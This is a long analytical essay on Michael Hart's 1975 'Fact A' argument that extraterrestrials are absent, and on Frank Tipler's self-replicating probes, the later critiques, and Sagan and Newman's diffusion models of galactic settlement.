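# Hart's Fact A: the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth as evidence that we are alone

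## Hart's 1975 paper and its argument from absence

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), the American astrophysicist Michael Hart used the name Fact A for the observation that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. He took it as strong evidence that human beings are the first civilization in the Galaxy. He reasoned that a civilization able to travel between stars would spread across the Galaxy in a small part of its age, so somebody should have settled here long ago. The eight-page paper, published in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society*, contains little mathematics beyond a fuel estimate and a crossing time. Much of the later dispute over whether we are alone goes back to it, although the dispute is usually named after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

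### The optimists, and a lunch in 1950

Hart was challenging astronomers who thought extraterrestrial civilizations were common. In *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii and the American astronomer Carl Sagan had reasoned that a large share of stars have planets, that most planetary systems include something like the Earth, that life develops on most such planets, and that intelligence follows on a good number of them. Sagan called the two of them "cautious optimists" in a passage reproduced on the readers' website Babelio, and estimated that perhaps 50,000 to one million civilizations were well ahead of ours. In *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, published in Scientific American in May 1975, Sagan and the radio astronomer Frank Drake gave a best guess of one million civilizations at or beyond our own level, which would put the nearest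 about 300 light-years away.

Such numbers come from the Drake equation, which gives the number of communicating civilizations as a product of seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of suitable planets in each system, the fractions of those planets on which life, intelligence and technology successively arise, and the average lifetime of a technological civilization. Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, set the first six at 10 stars a year, 1, 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the number of civilizations is a tenth of their average lifetime in years. If civilizations destroy themselves within a century, the Galaxy holds fewer than ten; if they last more than a hundred million years, it holds more than ten million. Sagan chose an average of ten million years, which gives a million civilizations,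 but he had no observation to support that choice. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, note that only three of the seven factors can be observed, so the formula can still yield almost any number.

Hart started from the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth, which anyone can check, and asked what it implies about the number of civilizations in the galaxy. He therefore did not need to estimate the individual factors that the Drake equation multiplies to get that number.

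Fermi had done much the same over lunch at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950, when he asked his companions "Where is everybody?" In *Where Is Everybody?* (1985), Jones collected letters from the three surviving companions, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. Konopinski and Teller remembered the laughter. York also remembered Fermi running through the probabilities of earthlike planets, of life, of humans and of lasting technology, and concluding that we "ought to have been visited long ago and many times over". According to York, Fermi then suggested that interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or that civilizations might not last long enough to manage it. On this account, Fermi doubted interstellar travel rather than the existence of extraterrestrials. But York added that he was much hazier about these last remarks, and that Jones should probably discount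 them.

York's caution weakens part of the best-known attack on the phrase "Fermi paradox", Gray's *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2015). Gray reads Fermi's question as a challenge to interstellar travel. He quotes York's recollection of Fermi's doubts but leaves out the caution and the estimate that visits were overdue. His argument still holds on a narrower point, since no witness recalled Fermi doubting that extraterrestrials exist or calling their absence a paradox.

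Gray's case is stronger on who published first. Fermi's question seems to have first appeared in print in a footnote to Sagan's 1963 paper. Hart was the first to publish the inference "they are not here; therefore they do not exist", in 1975. The term "Fermi's paradox" first appeared in March 1977, in an article by David Stephenson, who called Hart's answer to it the first and simplest. Gray prefers the name "Hart–Tipler argument", after Hart and the physicist Frank Tipler, who extended the idea in 1980. The matter may not be settled, since *The Origin of the 'Fermi Paradox'* (2018) finds that the history of the question is fairly straightforward by now but the history of the paradox is not.

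### What Fact A covers

Hart states Fact A as "There are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now." He adds in brackets that visitors may have come in the past, but that none of them remained to settle. Fact A therefore concerns only the absence of a settled population on Earth today, and neither a landing fifty million years ago nor a dead probe in the asteroid belt would contradict it.

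Later writers often broaden Fact A. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, quote it correctly but later gloss it as a lack of evidence for extraterrestrials anywhere in the Solar System, which is much harder to defend. Freitas (1985), in *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, estimated that at least 99.999% of orbital space and 99.96% of planetary and asteroidal surface had not been searched well enough to notice an artifact one to ten metres across. Spacecraft have since photographed the Moon and Mars in far more detail, but the figure for open space is much less outdated. *Framing the Possibility Space for Technosignature Searches* (2026) still allows for extraterrestrial technology, or its relics, in our neighbourhood that we would fail to recognize.

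None of this contradicts Fact A, Hart's observation that there are no extraterrestrials on Earth, but it does affect his conclusion that we are alone. A working probe in orbit around Saturn would mean that others exist, and Fact A would still be true. Fact A is hard to dispute because it is narrow, but Hart therefore needs more argument to get from it to his conclusion.

### An argument by elimination

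Hart first states the inference in a few loose lines and then calls it incomplete, since something else might explain the same fact. The full argument can go into seven steps:

1. No intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now.
2. If other civilizations had arisen in the Galaxy, one or more would have settled here by now, unless travel between stars is infeasible, or they all stayed away for reasons of their own, or they have not had time, or they came and did not remain.
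3. Travel between stars is feasible.
4. No motive, political arrangement or habit of self-destruction would have kept every civilization away at every time.
5. There has been ample time.
6. Past visits do not help, because someone else should have come later and stayed.
7. It is therefore very likely that ours is the only civilization in the Galaxy.

Hart reaches his conclusion by eliminating the alternatives, not by showing directly that life or intelligence is rare. He sorts the alternatives into physical explanations, sociological explanations, temporal explanations and those that suppose a past visit. He says he intends these four groups to cover every plausible alternative, and his argument depends heavily on their doing so. He calculates the fuel a starship needs and the time a civilization needs to cross the Galaxy. Everything else, including his whole case against sociological explanations,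 is judgement about what is plausible.

### Physical explanations

At a tenth of the speed of light, a one-way trip to Sirius takes 88 years. Hart mentions suspended animation and travellers with very long lives, but he thought the method least dependent on future science was a large, comfortable ship on which several generations would live and die before arrival.

He then asks whether such a ship could carry its own fuel. A ship of mass M moving at 0.1c, a tenth of the speed of light, has a kinetic energy of about 0.005Mc². Fusing a mass F of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007Fc². If one third of that energy ends up in the motion of the ship, then

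0.005Mc² = 0.007Fc² ÷ 3, which gives F ≈ 2.14M.

With a combined mass of 3.14M, the ship and its fuel can reach cruising speed but cannot stop. To brake at its destination, the ship must still have a mass of 3.14M when it reaches cruising speed, so the starting mass must be 3.14 times larger, or about 9.9M. That is roughly nine tonnes of hydrogen for each tonne of ship. At 0.09c the ratio falls to 6.5 to one. Hart calls the requirement modest. Edward Purcell had earlier calculated enormous ratios, but Hart says this was only because Purcell considered flight close to the speed of light.

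The arithmetic is right, though the allowance of one third is more generous than it looks. By the ordinary rocket equation, a ship that reaches 0.1c on a mass ratio of 3.14 needs an exhaust speed of about 0.087c. To achieve that, an engine would have to burn all of its hydrogen and put more than half of the energy into the jet. Nobody has built a fusion rocket. Still, the calculation shows that energy is no barrier in principle. Wright and colleagues point out that humans have already launched craft that are leaving the solar system at around a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. These craft show that an object can make the trip, though they will need about 100,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest stars.

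Hart offers little evidence that people could survive an interstellar voyage. He dismisses the dangers of cosmic rays, meteoroids and weightlessness by citing the success of Apollo and Skylab, but the longest Skylab mission lasted 84 days, while the trip to Sirius would take 88 years. He also asserts, in a single sentence, that a sealed community could hold together for generations if carefully planned.

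Hart's travellers are living beings, though he is often wrongly credited with self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at each destination and send them on. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, cites Hart among those who argued that waves of such probes could engulf the Galaxy, and treats Fact A as evidence about whether anyone ever launched one. Hart's paper mentions robots in only one sentence, as a possible crew for a ship carrying frozen zygotes, in a list of methods he calls highly speculative; the argument from self-replicating machines is Tipler's. The difference matters because doubts about shipboard society or the wish to emigrate apply to a colonizing species but need not apply to machines. Kipping himself urges readers to distinguish the two kinds of expansion.

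### Sociological explanations

Most of the rival explanations belong in this category. Hart's three examples are that advanced civilizations turn to spiritual contemplation, that they destroy themselves in nuclear wars, and that they have set the Earth aside as a wildlife preserve. The last is the zoo hypothesis, which John Ball published in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973). Ball supposed that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and deliberately leaves us alone.

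Hart gives the same reply to every sociological explanation. If the inhabitants of a planet of Vega cared only for contemplation in 600,000 BC, their descendants a thousand years later might not, nor those a thousand years after that. Even if the Vegans never changed, we could infer nothing from that about the inhabitants of Procyon, Sirius or Altair. A sociological explanation works only if it holds for every civilization in the Galaxy throughout its history, and Hart finds that unbelievable. Wright and colleagues call overlooking this requirement the "monocultural fallacy" and consider Hart's point the most underappreciated part of the paper. The burden of proof therefore falls much more heavily on the sociological explanation. In a later account of arguments like Hart's, Drake noted that they do not require any significant fraction of civilizations to set out.

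The strength of this objection depends on how many civilizations there are. If each one independently has a 90% chance of never settling other worlds, the chance that all of them stay at home is 73% with three civilizations, 35% with ten, and about one in 38,000 with a hundred. The objection is very strong if there are a million civilizations, Sagan's figure, but weak if there are only a handful. Defenders of a sociological explanation can therefore argue that there are few civilizations. Wright and colleagues answer that this concedes that intelligent life is rare. It does, but Hart wanted to show something stronger, that we are the first. In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, Corbet (2025) proposes a modest number of civilizations in the Galaxy, none of which has both the technology and the desire for engineering on a vast scale, and none of which colonizes much of it.

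The arithmetic also assumes that civilizations decide independently, which need not be true under the zoo hypothesis. One old and powerful civilization could keep all the others away from Earth, and the explanation would then have to hold only for that civilization. Hart does not consider this version. Kipping reports a reply from Duncan Forgan, who argued in 2017 that a single policy across the whole Galaxy looks contrived, given its size and the finite speed of light.

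Hart also objects that astronomers should explain a physical fact by known laws and testable hypotheses, and that nobody had suggested a way to test the zoo hypothesis or its relatives. Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, quotes a prediction by Ball that almost invites this objection: "we shall never find them because they do not want to be found". The difficulty of testing the hypothesis is a fair reason for scientists to work on something else, but it does not make the hypothesis improbable, as an argument by elimination requires. Hart's own expectation that civilizations spread is also a claim about behaviour, and its only evidence is one species that colonized every part of the globe it could. He partly concedes this when he says that he does not offer the human record as proof of how others must behave.

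### Temporal explanations

Hart considers the possibility that extraterrestrials may not have had time to reach Earth. To estimate how long the trip would take, he asks how soon our own descendants could reach a given planet. He supposes that they send expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, and that the colonies then send out expeditions of their own, and so on. Without pauses between voyages, the settlement front, which is the edge of the settled region, advances at 0.1c and crosses most of the Galaxy within 650,000 years. If each colony waits about as long as a voyage takes before it launches the next one, the time roughly doubles.

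Hart rounds up to two million years and uses this as his unit of time. The Galaxy is about ten billion years old, or 5,000 units. Anyone who explains the absence of extraterrestrials by lack of time must therefore believe that the first civilization with the means and the wish to travel took some 5,000 units to appear, and that ours, the second, appeared less than one unit later. Hart calls this a remarkable coincidence, possible in theory but highly unlikely.

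Hart's weakest assumption here is that colonies pause only briefly before sending out new ships. A colony that lands after a voyage of 200 years has only about 200 more to become a society that can build starships. But his conclusion holds even if colonization is much slower. If every colony waited 10,000 years between hops of 20 light-years, crossing the Galaxy would take about 33 million years, still only one three-hundredth of its age. The temporal explanation works only if the spread is far slower than that, as Sagan and his colleague William Newman later argued it would be.

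The coincidence might also have a cause. Wright and colleagues discuss a proposal that gamma-ray bursts, violent explosions that were more frequent when the Galaxy was young, sterilized large regions too often for civilizations to develop. As the bursts grew rarer, many planets would have become safe at around the same time, and their civilizations would be similar in age. This would make the coincidence less strange, but a common start accurate to 200 million years would still leave odds of only about one in a hundred that a second civilization arose within two million years of the first. Wright and colleagues conclude that, without some such mechanism, life should have arisen many billions of years ago if it is common.

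### Visitors who did not stay

Fact A allows for past visits, so Hart addresses them separately. If visitors first came within the last 5,000 years, we still need to explain why nobody came earlier. If they could have, something must have held them all back, which is again a sociological explanation. If they came as soon as they were able, they arrived within one four-hundredth of a time unit of our own space age, an even less likely coincidence than the one before. A visit 50 million years ago involves no coincidence, but every civilization that could have settled here since then must have chosen not to. Hart treats belief in flying saucers as a denial of Fact A and sets it aside because very few astronomers share it.

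Hart does not discuss the possibility that a colony settled on Earth and died out. His remarks about motives do not apply to such a colony, because nobody in it chose to leave, and the Earth would be as empty today as if no one had come. Wright and colleagues find it hard to imagine that we could miss the colony's traces. Weather and plate movement raise the question of how long those traces would last, but Hart did not have to answer it because he counted only living settlers.

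### Not a paradox

Gray points to this gap, among others. He treats the argument as a reductio ad absurdum: if technological extraterrestrials existed, they would be here; they are not here, so they do not exist. The argument depends on other premises, and he lists four that nobody has proved: interstellar travel is feasible, the Galaxy would fill up quickly, the Earth would be among the hundred billion or more colonized worlds, and the colonized state would last for many millions or billions of years. He remarks that people two hundred years ago could have said "they are not here" of the dinosaurs.

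He is right that there is no paradox, because a paradox needs premises that are hard to give up, and any of these four might be false. But Hart defends all of them except the permanence of settlement. He gives reasons to think that travel is feasible and that settlement would be fast. He also argues that the Sun would not escape notice for long, since a neighbouring colony would reach it within a few thousand years even if the first settlers nearby ignored it.

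Freitas makes a more formal objection. He argues that our failure to see extraterrestrials does not deductively imply that they don't exist, even given the premises "if they exist, they are probably here" and "if they are here, we would probably see them". This is correct, and would defeat a proof. But Hart wrote of "strong evidence" and of what is "very likely", so his critics have to show that the probabilities are low, which is harder than showing that they are not certainties.

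### Hart's conclusion

Hart concludes that we are probably the first civilization in our Galaxy. He allows that our descendants might meet a few others that never took up interstellar travel, though there could well be none. He leaves the question of why we came first to research on biochemistry and on the formation of planets and atmospheres, and he later worked on the origin of life himself.

Hart draws two corollaries. The first is that an extensive search for radio messages is "probably a waste of time and money". Such searches were under discussion in 1975. Sagan and Drake estimated that astronomers would have to listen to 200,000 stars for a fair chance of detecting a single message, and had so far tried little more than 200. In Scientific American they described Project Cyclops, a proposed array of 1,500 radio dishes that might cost up to ten billion dollars. Hart's corollary is somewhat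 weaker than his conclusion, because a civilization that stays at home can still transmit, and Fact A is evidence against such civilizations only on the assumption that they would be a small minority.

The other corollary is that cultures descended from ours will probably occupy most of the habitable planets in the Galaxy. Hart could dismiss self-destruction as an explanation for the silence of 10,000 civilizations because every one of them would have had to destroy itself. But if ours is the only civilization, its self-destruction alone would be enough to make this prediction false.

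## Tipler's self-replicating probes, 1980 to 1982

Hart's travellers had to survive the voyage, hold a society together and then want to move on. The American physicist Frank Tipler replaced them with machines. His paper *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* appeared in the same journal as Hart's in 1980, and in Catalan a year later as *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*. Tipler argued that any civilization capable of interstellar radio would soon be able to build a self-replicating probe, and that one successful launch would be enough to reach every star in the Galaxy. In April 1981 he summarized the argument in a guest comment for the magazine Physics Today, again under the English title. In March 1982 the magazine printed a dozen letters about it under the heading *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, with Tipler's reply.

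Self-replicating probes made the argument depend much less on how long their builders survived. Probes already launched would continue after their builders died out, so self-destruction could explain the absence of visitors only if it happened before the first launch. Tipler considered that case, assuming that a species needs a century to get from interstellar radio to a self-replicating machine. Sagan's figures put the number of civilizations at a tenth of their average lifetime in years, so if all of them died out within that century, about ten would exist at any time. Tipler considered ten essentially the same as one, because such short-lived civilizations would generally be too far apart to communicate.

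### How the probe works

Tipler called the payload a von Neumann machine, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that a machine that can build anything, including itself, is possible in theory if it has the materials and a program to follow. Tipler's version would also have human-level intelligence. He described human beings as constructors of this kind, specialized for the surface of the Earth.

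When the probe reaches a star, it brakes and uses a solar sail or electric engine to move about the system in search of asteroids and comets. Tipler expected such debris around every star, including double stars without planets. The probe mines the debris, builds copies of itself and of the rocket that carried it, and launches them towards the nearest stars, where each copy does the same. The original then stays to explore the system and radios home what it finds. It could also start a colony of its builders' species without any of them making the trip. It would build a large habitat in open space from asteroid material, synthesize fertilized eggs from stored genetic information, and leave robots to raise the children.

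Tipler thought that almost any reason for sending radio messages was also a reason for launching a probe. A radio astronomer has to guess which frequency another species uses, and may hear nothing for millions of years. A probe would send back information about other stars whether or not anyone lived there, and it could announce itself to a planet's inhabitants by putting a thousand-mile "Drink Coca-Cola" sign into orbit. Eric Jones and Barham Smith of Los Alamos also thought that humanity may well be the Galaxy's first technological species, but they found it "very silly" to give the Galaxy to machines when the same technology could carry people.

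### Speed and cost

The settlement front advances by one hop in the time that a probe needs to fly to the next star and copy itself there. If the stars are a distance d apart, the probe's speed is v and copying takes a time t, then

speed of the front = d ÷ (d/v + t).

Tipler assumed that stars are 5 light-years apart, that probes travel at 0.05c and that each probe takes 100 years to copy itself. Each hop then takes 100 years of flight and 100 years of copying, so the probes spread at 0.025 light-years a year and cross the Galaxy, about 100,000 light-years wide, in 4 million years. Even a chemical rocket of 1980 would be fast enough for his argument. If it swung past Jupiter and fired again close to the Sun, it could leave the solar system at about 90 kilometres a second, or 3×10⁻⁴c. Each hop would last some 17,000 years, copying would add little to that, and the crossing would take about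 300 million years. That is far longer than Hart's two million years, but less than 3% of the Galaxy's age.

Tipler proposed starting with slow probes because they would be cheaper. A probe driven by nuclear explosions at 0.03c would cost about $3 trillion, almost all of it for fuel. That was roughly the gross national product of the United States at the time. Tipler put a slow probe at less than $1 billion. Three of them, to guard against failure, would cost about $3 billion, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. They could carry the plans for faster craft and build those at the first star from local material, so people on the home planet would never have to pay for the faster craft's fuel, but they would hear nothing for more than 10,000 years.

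The $3 billion does not include the cost of inventing the machine. Tipler assumed that people would develop self-replicating machines anyway because they would want them for other purposes. He held that humanity's rockets were good enough to start exploring the Galaxy the next day and that only the computer technology was missing. He relied on computer experts who expected the machine within a century. Jonathan Katz, of the University of California, Los Angeles, answered that no existing machine was intelligent, or any closer to reproducing itself than an abacus.

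Machine intelligence has since advanced much faster than physical self-replication. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, describes the rapid rise of neural networks but argues that language models lack the bodily contact with the physical world that a probe would need. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, notes that no current system beyond Earth can copy or even repair itself without supplies from home.

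Alex Ellery, a Canadian space engineer, is among the most committed defenders of Tipler's machines. In *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence* (2019), he reported that his group had almost completely 3D-printed electric motors, using materials it hoped to obtain in any star system. The metallurgist Peter Marinko is more doubtful. In *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), he points out that extracting metal from ore takes furnaces with heat-resistant linings, and that nobody knows how a probe would make its own computer chips. A probe can carry the parts it cannot make, but its supply then limits the number of copies. If each copy needed just one kilogram of imported parts, supplying 10¹¹ stars would take 100 million tonnes of them, all from home. Tipler's low cost estimate therefore depends on a machine that can make all its parts,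 since one that can make only 99% of them will eventually run out of the rest and stop copying itself.

### A limit on the number of civilizations

Tipler used the absence of probes to set an upper limit on p, the chance that a given star produces a civilization which attempts interstellar communication within about five billion years of the star's formation. He expressed p through a version of the Drake equation. Probes need at most another 300 million years to spread, so any such civilization around a star older than 5.3 billion years has had time to send one here. Tipler put the number of these stars, N, at about 10¹¹. Since no probes have arrived, p is at most about 1/N, or 10⁻¹¹. Allowing for stars without planets, he concluded that a habitable planet has at most about one chance in ten billion of producing life, then intelligence, and then an attempt to communicate. Multiplying p by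 the number of stars in the Galaxy gives one civilization, which is ours.

The limit on p is statistically reasonable. If p were exactly 10⁻¹¹, there would be a 37% chance that none of the 10¹¹ stars produced anyone. If p were three times larger, the chance would be only 5%. There is also little doubt that the Galaxy has enough old stars. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, cite an estimate that about 86% of the Galaxy's stars formed before the Sun.

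John Willburn, of the US Army Electronic Proving Ground, accused Tipler of circular reasoning. He argued that 1/N is the chance of picking the right star on the first try if exactly one star in N has a civilization. It does not measure how likely a star is to produce one, he said, and anyone who uses it that way has already assumed that there is only one. Tipler replied that he did not understand the criticism. He wrote that if his argument about probes is correct, any such civilization would already have contacted us, so we have in effect examined N stars and found nothing. He added that, strictly speaking, N should include only the stars where intelligence could have evolved.

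Tipler has the stronger argument here. His limit rests on the claim that probes would have arrived by now, which he derived from their speed and not from the assumption that we are alone. But Willburn is right about the last step. Tipler set p at 1/N and multiplied it by roughly N stars, so he would have got about one whatever the value of N. The 10¹¹ observations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they all depend on the premise that someone could build a self-replicating probe. If nobody can, we can't infer from the absence of probes whether anyone lives around those stars.

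### Drake on cost and motive

Frank Drake criticized what he called the readiness "to assume the possible to be the inevitable". A probe would need fuel for braking and equipment that could mine and process materials on surfaces its builders could not predict, and Drake guessed that it would weigh at least hundreds of tons. He doubted that anyone would pay for such a craft to learn something 100,000 years later. He could imagine supporting a mission that reported within about a century, but it would have to travel at about 0.1c and would need some 10²² joules, as much energy as the United States produced in a hundred years. He thought a society with such resources would rather improve its own planet and build colonies nearby. He suggested that extraterrestrials are living well in their own planetary systems and that we should listen for their radio signals.

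Tipler answered that his slow probes would stop in the outer part of a system and mine small bodies there, never landing on a planet. He now accepted a payload of 1,000 tons and put the price at $3 billion to $30 billion, depending on whether the probe was launched from the outer solar system or from Earth. A launch from Earth would require a rocket of 100 million tons, more than 30,000 times the weight of the one that took astronauts to the Moon. He also gave the cruising speed as 10⁻⁴c, a third of the figure in his 1980 paper. At that speed, crossing the Galaxy would take about a billion years, still less than a tenth of the Galaxy's age.

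Tipler said Drake had overestimated the cost of fast probes by two or three orders of magnitude. The energy would come from a series of fusion explosions, not from power stations. The fuel would cost about $100 trillion at current prices, but raw materials had been getting cheaper relative to wages for 200 years. If that continued for another four centuries, the price would fall to $100 billion, about half the American defence budget for 1982, and a civilization spread across its solar system would find the money more easily than we could.

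Both replies are fair on the physics, but they concern different probes. The slow probe is affordable but reports only after tens of thousands of years. The fast one would report within a lifetime, but it is affordable only if a price trend lasts for six centuries. Drake had asked who would want to pay, and Michael Gerver, of the Plasma Fusion Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, put the question in Tipler's own terms. He could easily believe that a species has less than one chance in 10¹⁰ of spending $30 billion on a project with no return for 10,000 years. In that case every habitable planet in the Galaxy might have intelligent inhabitants, because Tipler's limit applies only to the combined chance of life, intelligence and an attempt at contact, and does not show which of them is small.

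Hart's reply to sociological explanations applies here, since Gerver needs billions of species to refuse without exception. Tipler didn't need even one whole species to be willing, because a single group within it could launch the probe. Still, the refusals might have a common cause. Gregory Benford, a physicist at the University of California, Irvine, argued that natural selection is unlikely to produce intelligent beings who live for thousands of years, and that humans have never planned research far beyond their own lifetimes.

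### Losing control

Benford's main objection was that the probes would be dangerous. Cosmic rays would damage their programs and no copying process is perfect, so the machines would mutate as living things do. They might compete with their makers for raw materials or return to destroy the home planet. A society able to plan a thousand years ahead would foresee this and keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light-years). Benford imagined thousands of such regions in the Galaxy with little overlap. A region 300 parsecs in radius covers about one part in 2,600 of the Galaxy's disc, so with a hundred such regions there would still be a 96% chance that the Sun lies outside all of them.

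In his 1980 paper, Tipler had given three answers to the fear of losing control of the probes. The builders could integrate the controlling program so closely with the rest of the programming that a copy without it would not work. They could have the probes found colonies of the builders' species, which would destroy any machine that escaped control. Or they could accept the loss of control, because a von Neumann machine would be an intelligent being made of metal instead of flesh. Tipler expected advanced cultures to extend rights to such machines, much as human societies had extended them to more and more people. He added that a species too prejudiced to do so would probably also fear other species, and would launch probes to claim the Galaxy before anyone else did.

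Engineers have worked mainly on the safeguards. Ellery proposes error-correcting codes for the probes' instructions and a limit on the number of generations. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), an editorial on the dispute, describes a counter modelled on the one that limits how often living cells divide; when it runs out, the machine's memory degrades. But Benford's cautious society could also use such a counter to keep its probes from crossing the Galaxy. In hops of 5 light-years, the crossing takes 20,000 generations, so a limit of 200 would stop the probes about 1,000 light-years from home. The editorial estimates 24 generations for the whole Galaxy, which implies flights of thousands of light-years each.

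Mutation is also a problem for Benford. If copying errors are unavoidable, some probe will eventually lose the instruction to stay near home, and its descendants will travel on. His boundary therefore holds only if control is nearly perfect, in which case the probes are not especially dangerous. Sagan and Newman went on to argue that a society that distrusted its controls would do better to build no such machines. The Nadj family, three readers from California, suggested instead that the machines would attack one another for raw materials. Ellery replies to arguments of this kind that populations of predators and prey rise and fall in cycles, and need not die out.

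### From Earth to the solar system

Hart's Fact A concerns the Earth, whereas Tipler's argument predicts a probe in every planetary system, but not on every planet. He suggested that species could agree to build their colonies only around stars without inhabited planets. The absence of extraterrestrials on Earth is therefore no evidence against his probes, so he had to claim that there are no probes anywhere in the solar system. He seems to have known that this claim was less secure, because he put a question mark in brackets after the word "fact" when he listed it among his paper's premises.

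Freitas directed much of *There Is No Fermi Paradox* at this claim. Besides criticizing its logic, he objected that nobody had established that probes were absent. He calculated that existing surveys could not have noticed an object one to ten metres across at more than 0.01 to 1 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Cameras had covered less than 1% of the Moon in enough detail to show such an object, and a large habitat in the asteroid belt would have looked like an asteroid. Four decades later, Vidal and colleagues likewise call Hart's and Tipler's inference flawed because astronomers have barely begun to search systematically for probes or traces of visits.

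How much the failure to see a probe matters depends on how likely astronomers were to notice one. If they had one chance in a hundred of noticing a probe that was there, not seeing one lowers the odds of its presence by only about 1%. Tipler therefore had to argue that probes would be conspicuous. He argued that they would probably have arrived millions of years ago, when the Earth had only single-celled life and there was no one to hide from, and that their debris would by now fill the asteroid belt. He considered the lack of such debris the strongest evidence that extraterrestrials do not exist.

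That evidence has weakened, largely through the work of Ellery, who supports Tipler. In 2019 Ellery still counted the absence of probes in the asteroid belt as evidence against extraterrestrials, but by 2025 had worked through the chemistry and concluded that traces of processing on asteroids are unlikely to turn up. A machine that must make everything it uses would recycle its waste and repair its old equipment. The clays it produced would resemble natural ones, and signs of mining would be hard to recognize on the many asteroids that are loose piles of rubble. Ivliev expects long-range probes to weigh around ten kilograms and be mostly inactive, yet treats their absence from the solar system as informative. No one has looked closely enough to establish that such probes are absent.

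Tipler conceded that the evidence was not completely conclusive, because beings with very advanced technology could be hiding from us in the solar system. He thought this possibility deserved little respect, and compared belief in extraterrestrials in the Galaxy to the belief that flying saucers are alien spacecraft. The comparison is apt for beings who hide on purpose, but a dead machine two metres long would go unnoticed even if no one had hidden it.

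### Proxmire and NASA

In 1981, before the letters appeared in Physics Today, Senator William Proxmire, a Democrat from Wisconsin, cited Tipler when he ended the following year's funding for NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Gray quotes him as reasoning that anyone able to send messages between the stars would also have learned to travel between them, and so would be here by now. Proxmire's wording closely follows a sentence from the opening of Tipler's 1980 paper, but omits the later admission that the evidence was inconclusive. NASA restarted the programme, but Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada had it cancelled again in 1993. Gray found that the government funded no such searches over the next two decades.

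## Sagan and Newman's reply and later models of settlement

Hart and Tipler had set out to refute Sagan's estimate of a million civilizations. Sagan and his Cornell colleague William Newman replied in two papers. In 1981 they argued that living settlers would spread too slowly to have reached us, and in 1983 that no prudent civilization would build Tipler's machines. Later authors looked for ways settlement could stall or leave gaps, so that extraterrestrials could be absent from Earth even if the Galaxy had many civilizations.

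### Settlement as diffusion

In their 1978 report *Galactic Civilizations*, which became a 1981 paper in *Icarus*, Newman and Sagan accused Hart of confusing the speed of a starship with the speed at which settlement spreads. They argued that each colony needs time to build up its population and industry before it can found others. As an example, they traced the exploration of the solar system back to the Phoenicians, who settled Carthage. The Carthaginians settled ports in Iberia, the Iberians reached America, and the United States launched the spacecraft, with centuries or millennia between steps.

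They took their mathematics from ecology, where it describes how muskrats spread across central Europe after people introduced them there in 1905. Each muskrat wanders off in a random direction before it breeds, and the population as a whole diffuses outwards. In one dimension, their equation for settlers is

∂ρ/∂t = γρ(1 − ρ/ρₛ) + ∂/∂x [D(ρ/ρₛ)ᴺ ∂ρ/∂x].

Here ρ is the density of the population at position x and time t, and ρₛ is the highest density that the planets there can support. The term with γ describes local growth: a small population grows at the rate γ a year, and growth stops when ρ reaches ρₛ. The term with D describes migration from crowded places to emptier ones. The diffusion coefficient D measures how readily people move, and the exponent N how much crowding encourages them to. The solution is a front that advances at a steady speed

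v = k√(γD), with D = ΨΔx²/6,

where Ψ is the fraction of a planet's population that emigrates each year, Δx is the distance to the next habitable planet, and k is a number near one (2 if N is 0, 0.71 if N is 1). The speed of the ships does not appear. Newman and Sagan remarked that even travel faster than light would make little difference, because the interval between one colonizing venture and the next sets the pace.

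Newman and Sagan set population growth, γ, at 0.01% a year, compared with about 2% for humanity when they wrote and 0.06% in the centuries before 1750. They set Ψ at 10⁻⁸, roughly one ship carrying 10,000 people every century from a planet as populous as the Earth, and Δx at about 10 light-years. With k = 1, the front moves at about four millionths of the speed of light and would take 24 billion years to cross the Galaxy, compared with two million in Hart's estimate. If the number of civilizations is a tenth of their average lifetime in years, as Sagan usually assumed, settlers from the nearest one would take 33 million years to cover the 140 or so light-years to Earth. With no population growth, they would take 13 billion. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) gives a lower threshold for the published version, three million years. Newman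 and Sagan doubted that any civilization would go on colonizing for so long, and held that settlers have not reached the Earth because there are "too many worlds to be conquered".

Sagan and Newman described these results as insensitive to the inputs, since the speed varies only with the square roots of γ and Ψ. But Ψ is extremely uncertain. They estimated that it was about 3×10⁻⁴ during the European colonization of North America in the eighteenth century, which is 30,000 times the value they chose. With that higher value and no other change, the front crosses the Galaxy in about 140 million years. They rejected the higher value as too expensive for interstellar flight, so the slowness of the front depends heavily on a judgement about cost.

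Newman and Sagan had a better argument for low growth. If a population grew by 2% a year and its colonists travelled at the speed of light, it would fill every habitable planet within 160 light-years in 500 years, and growth would then have to fall. This holds for any species, so it meets Hart's demand for an explanation that covers every civilization. But it shows only that populations must stop growing once their planets are full. In the equation, γ is the growth rate on a nearly empty planet, where settlers have ample room to multiply. Newman and Sagan anticipated this objection, arguing that generations of strict birth control aboard ship would shape the settlers' habits. That may be true of some settlers, but hardly of all.

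### Jones's faster fronts

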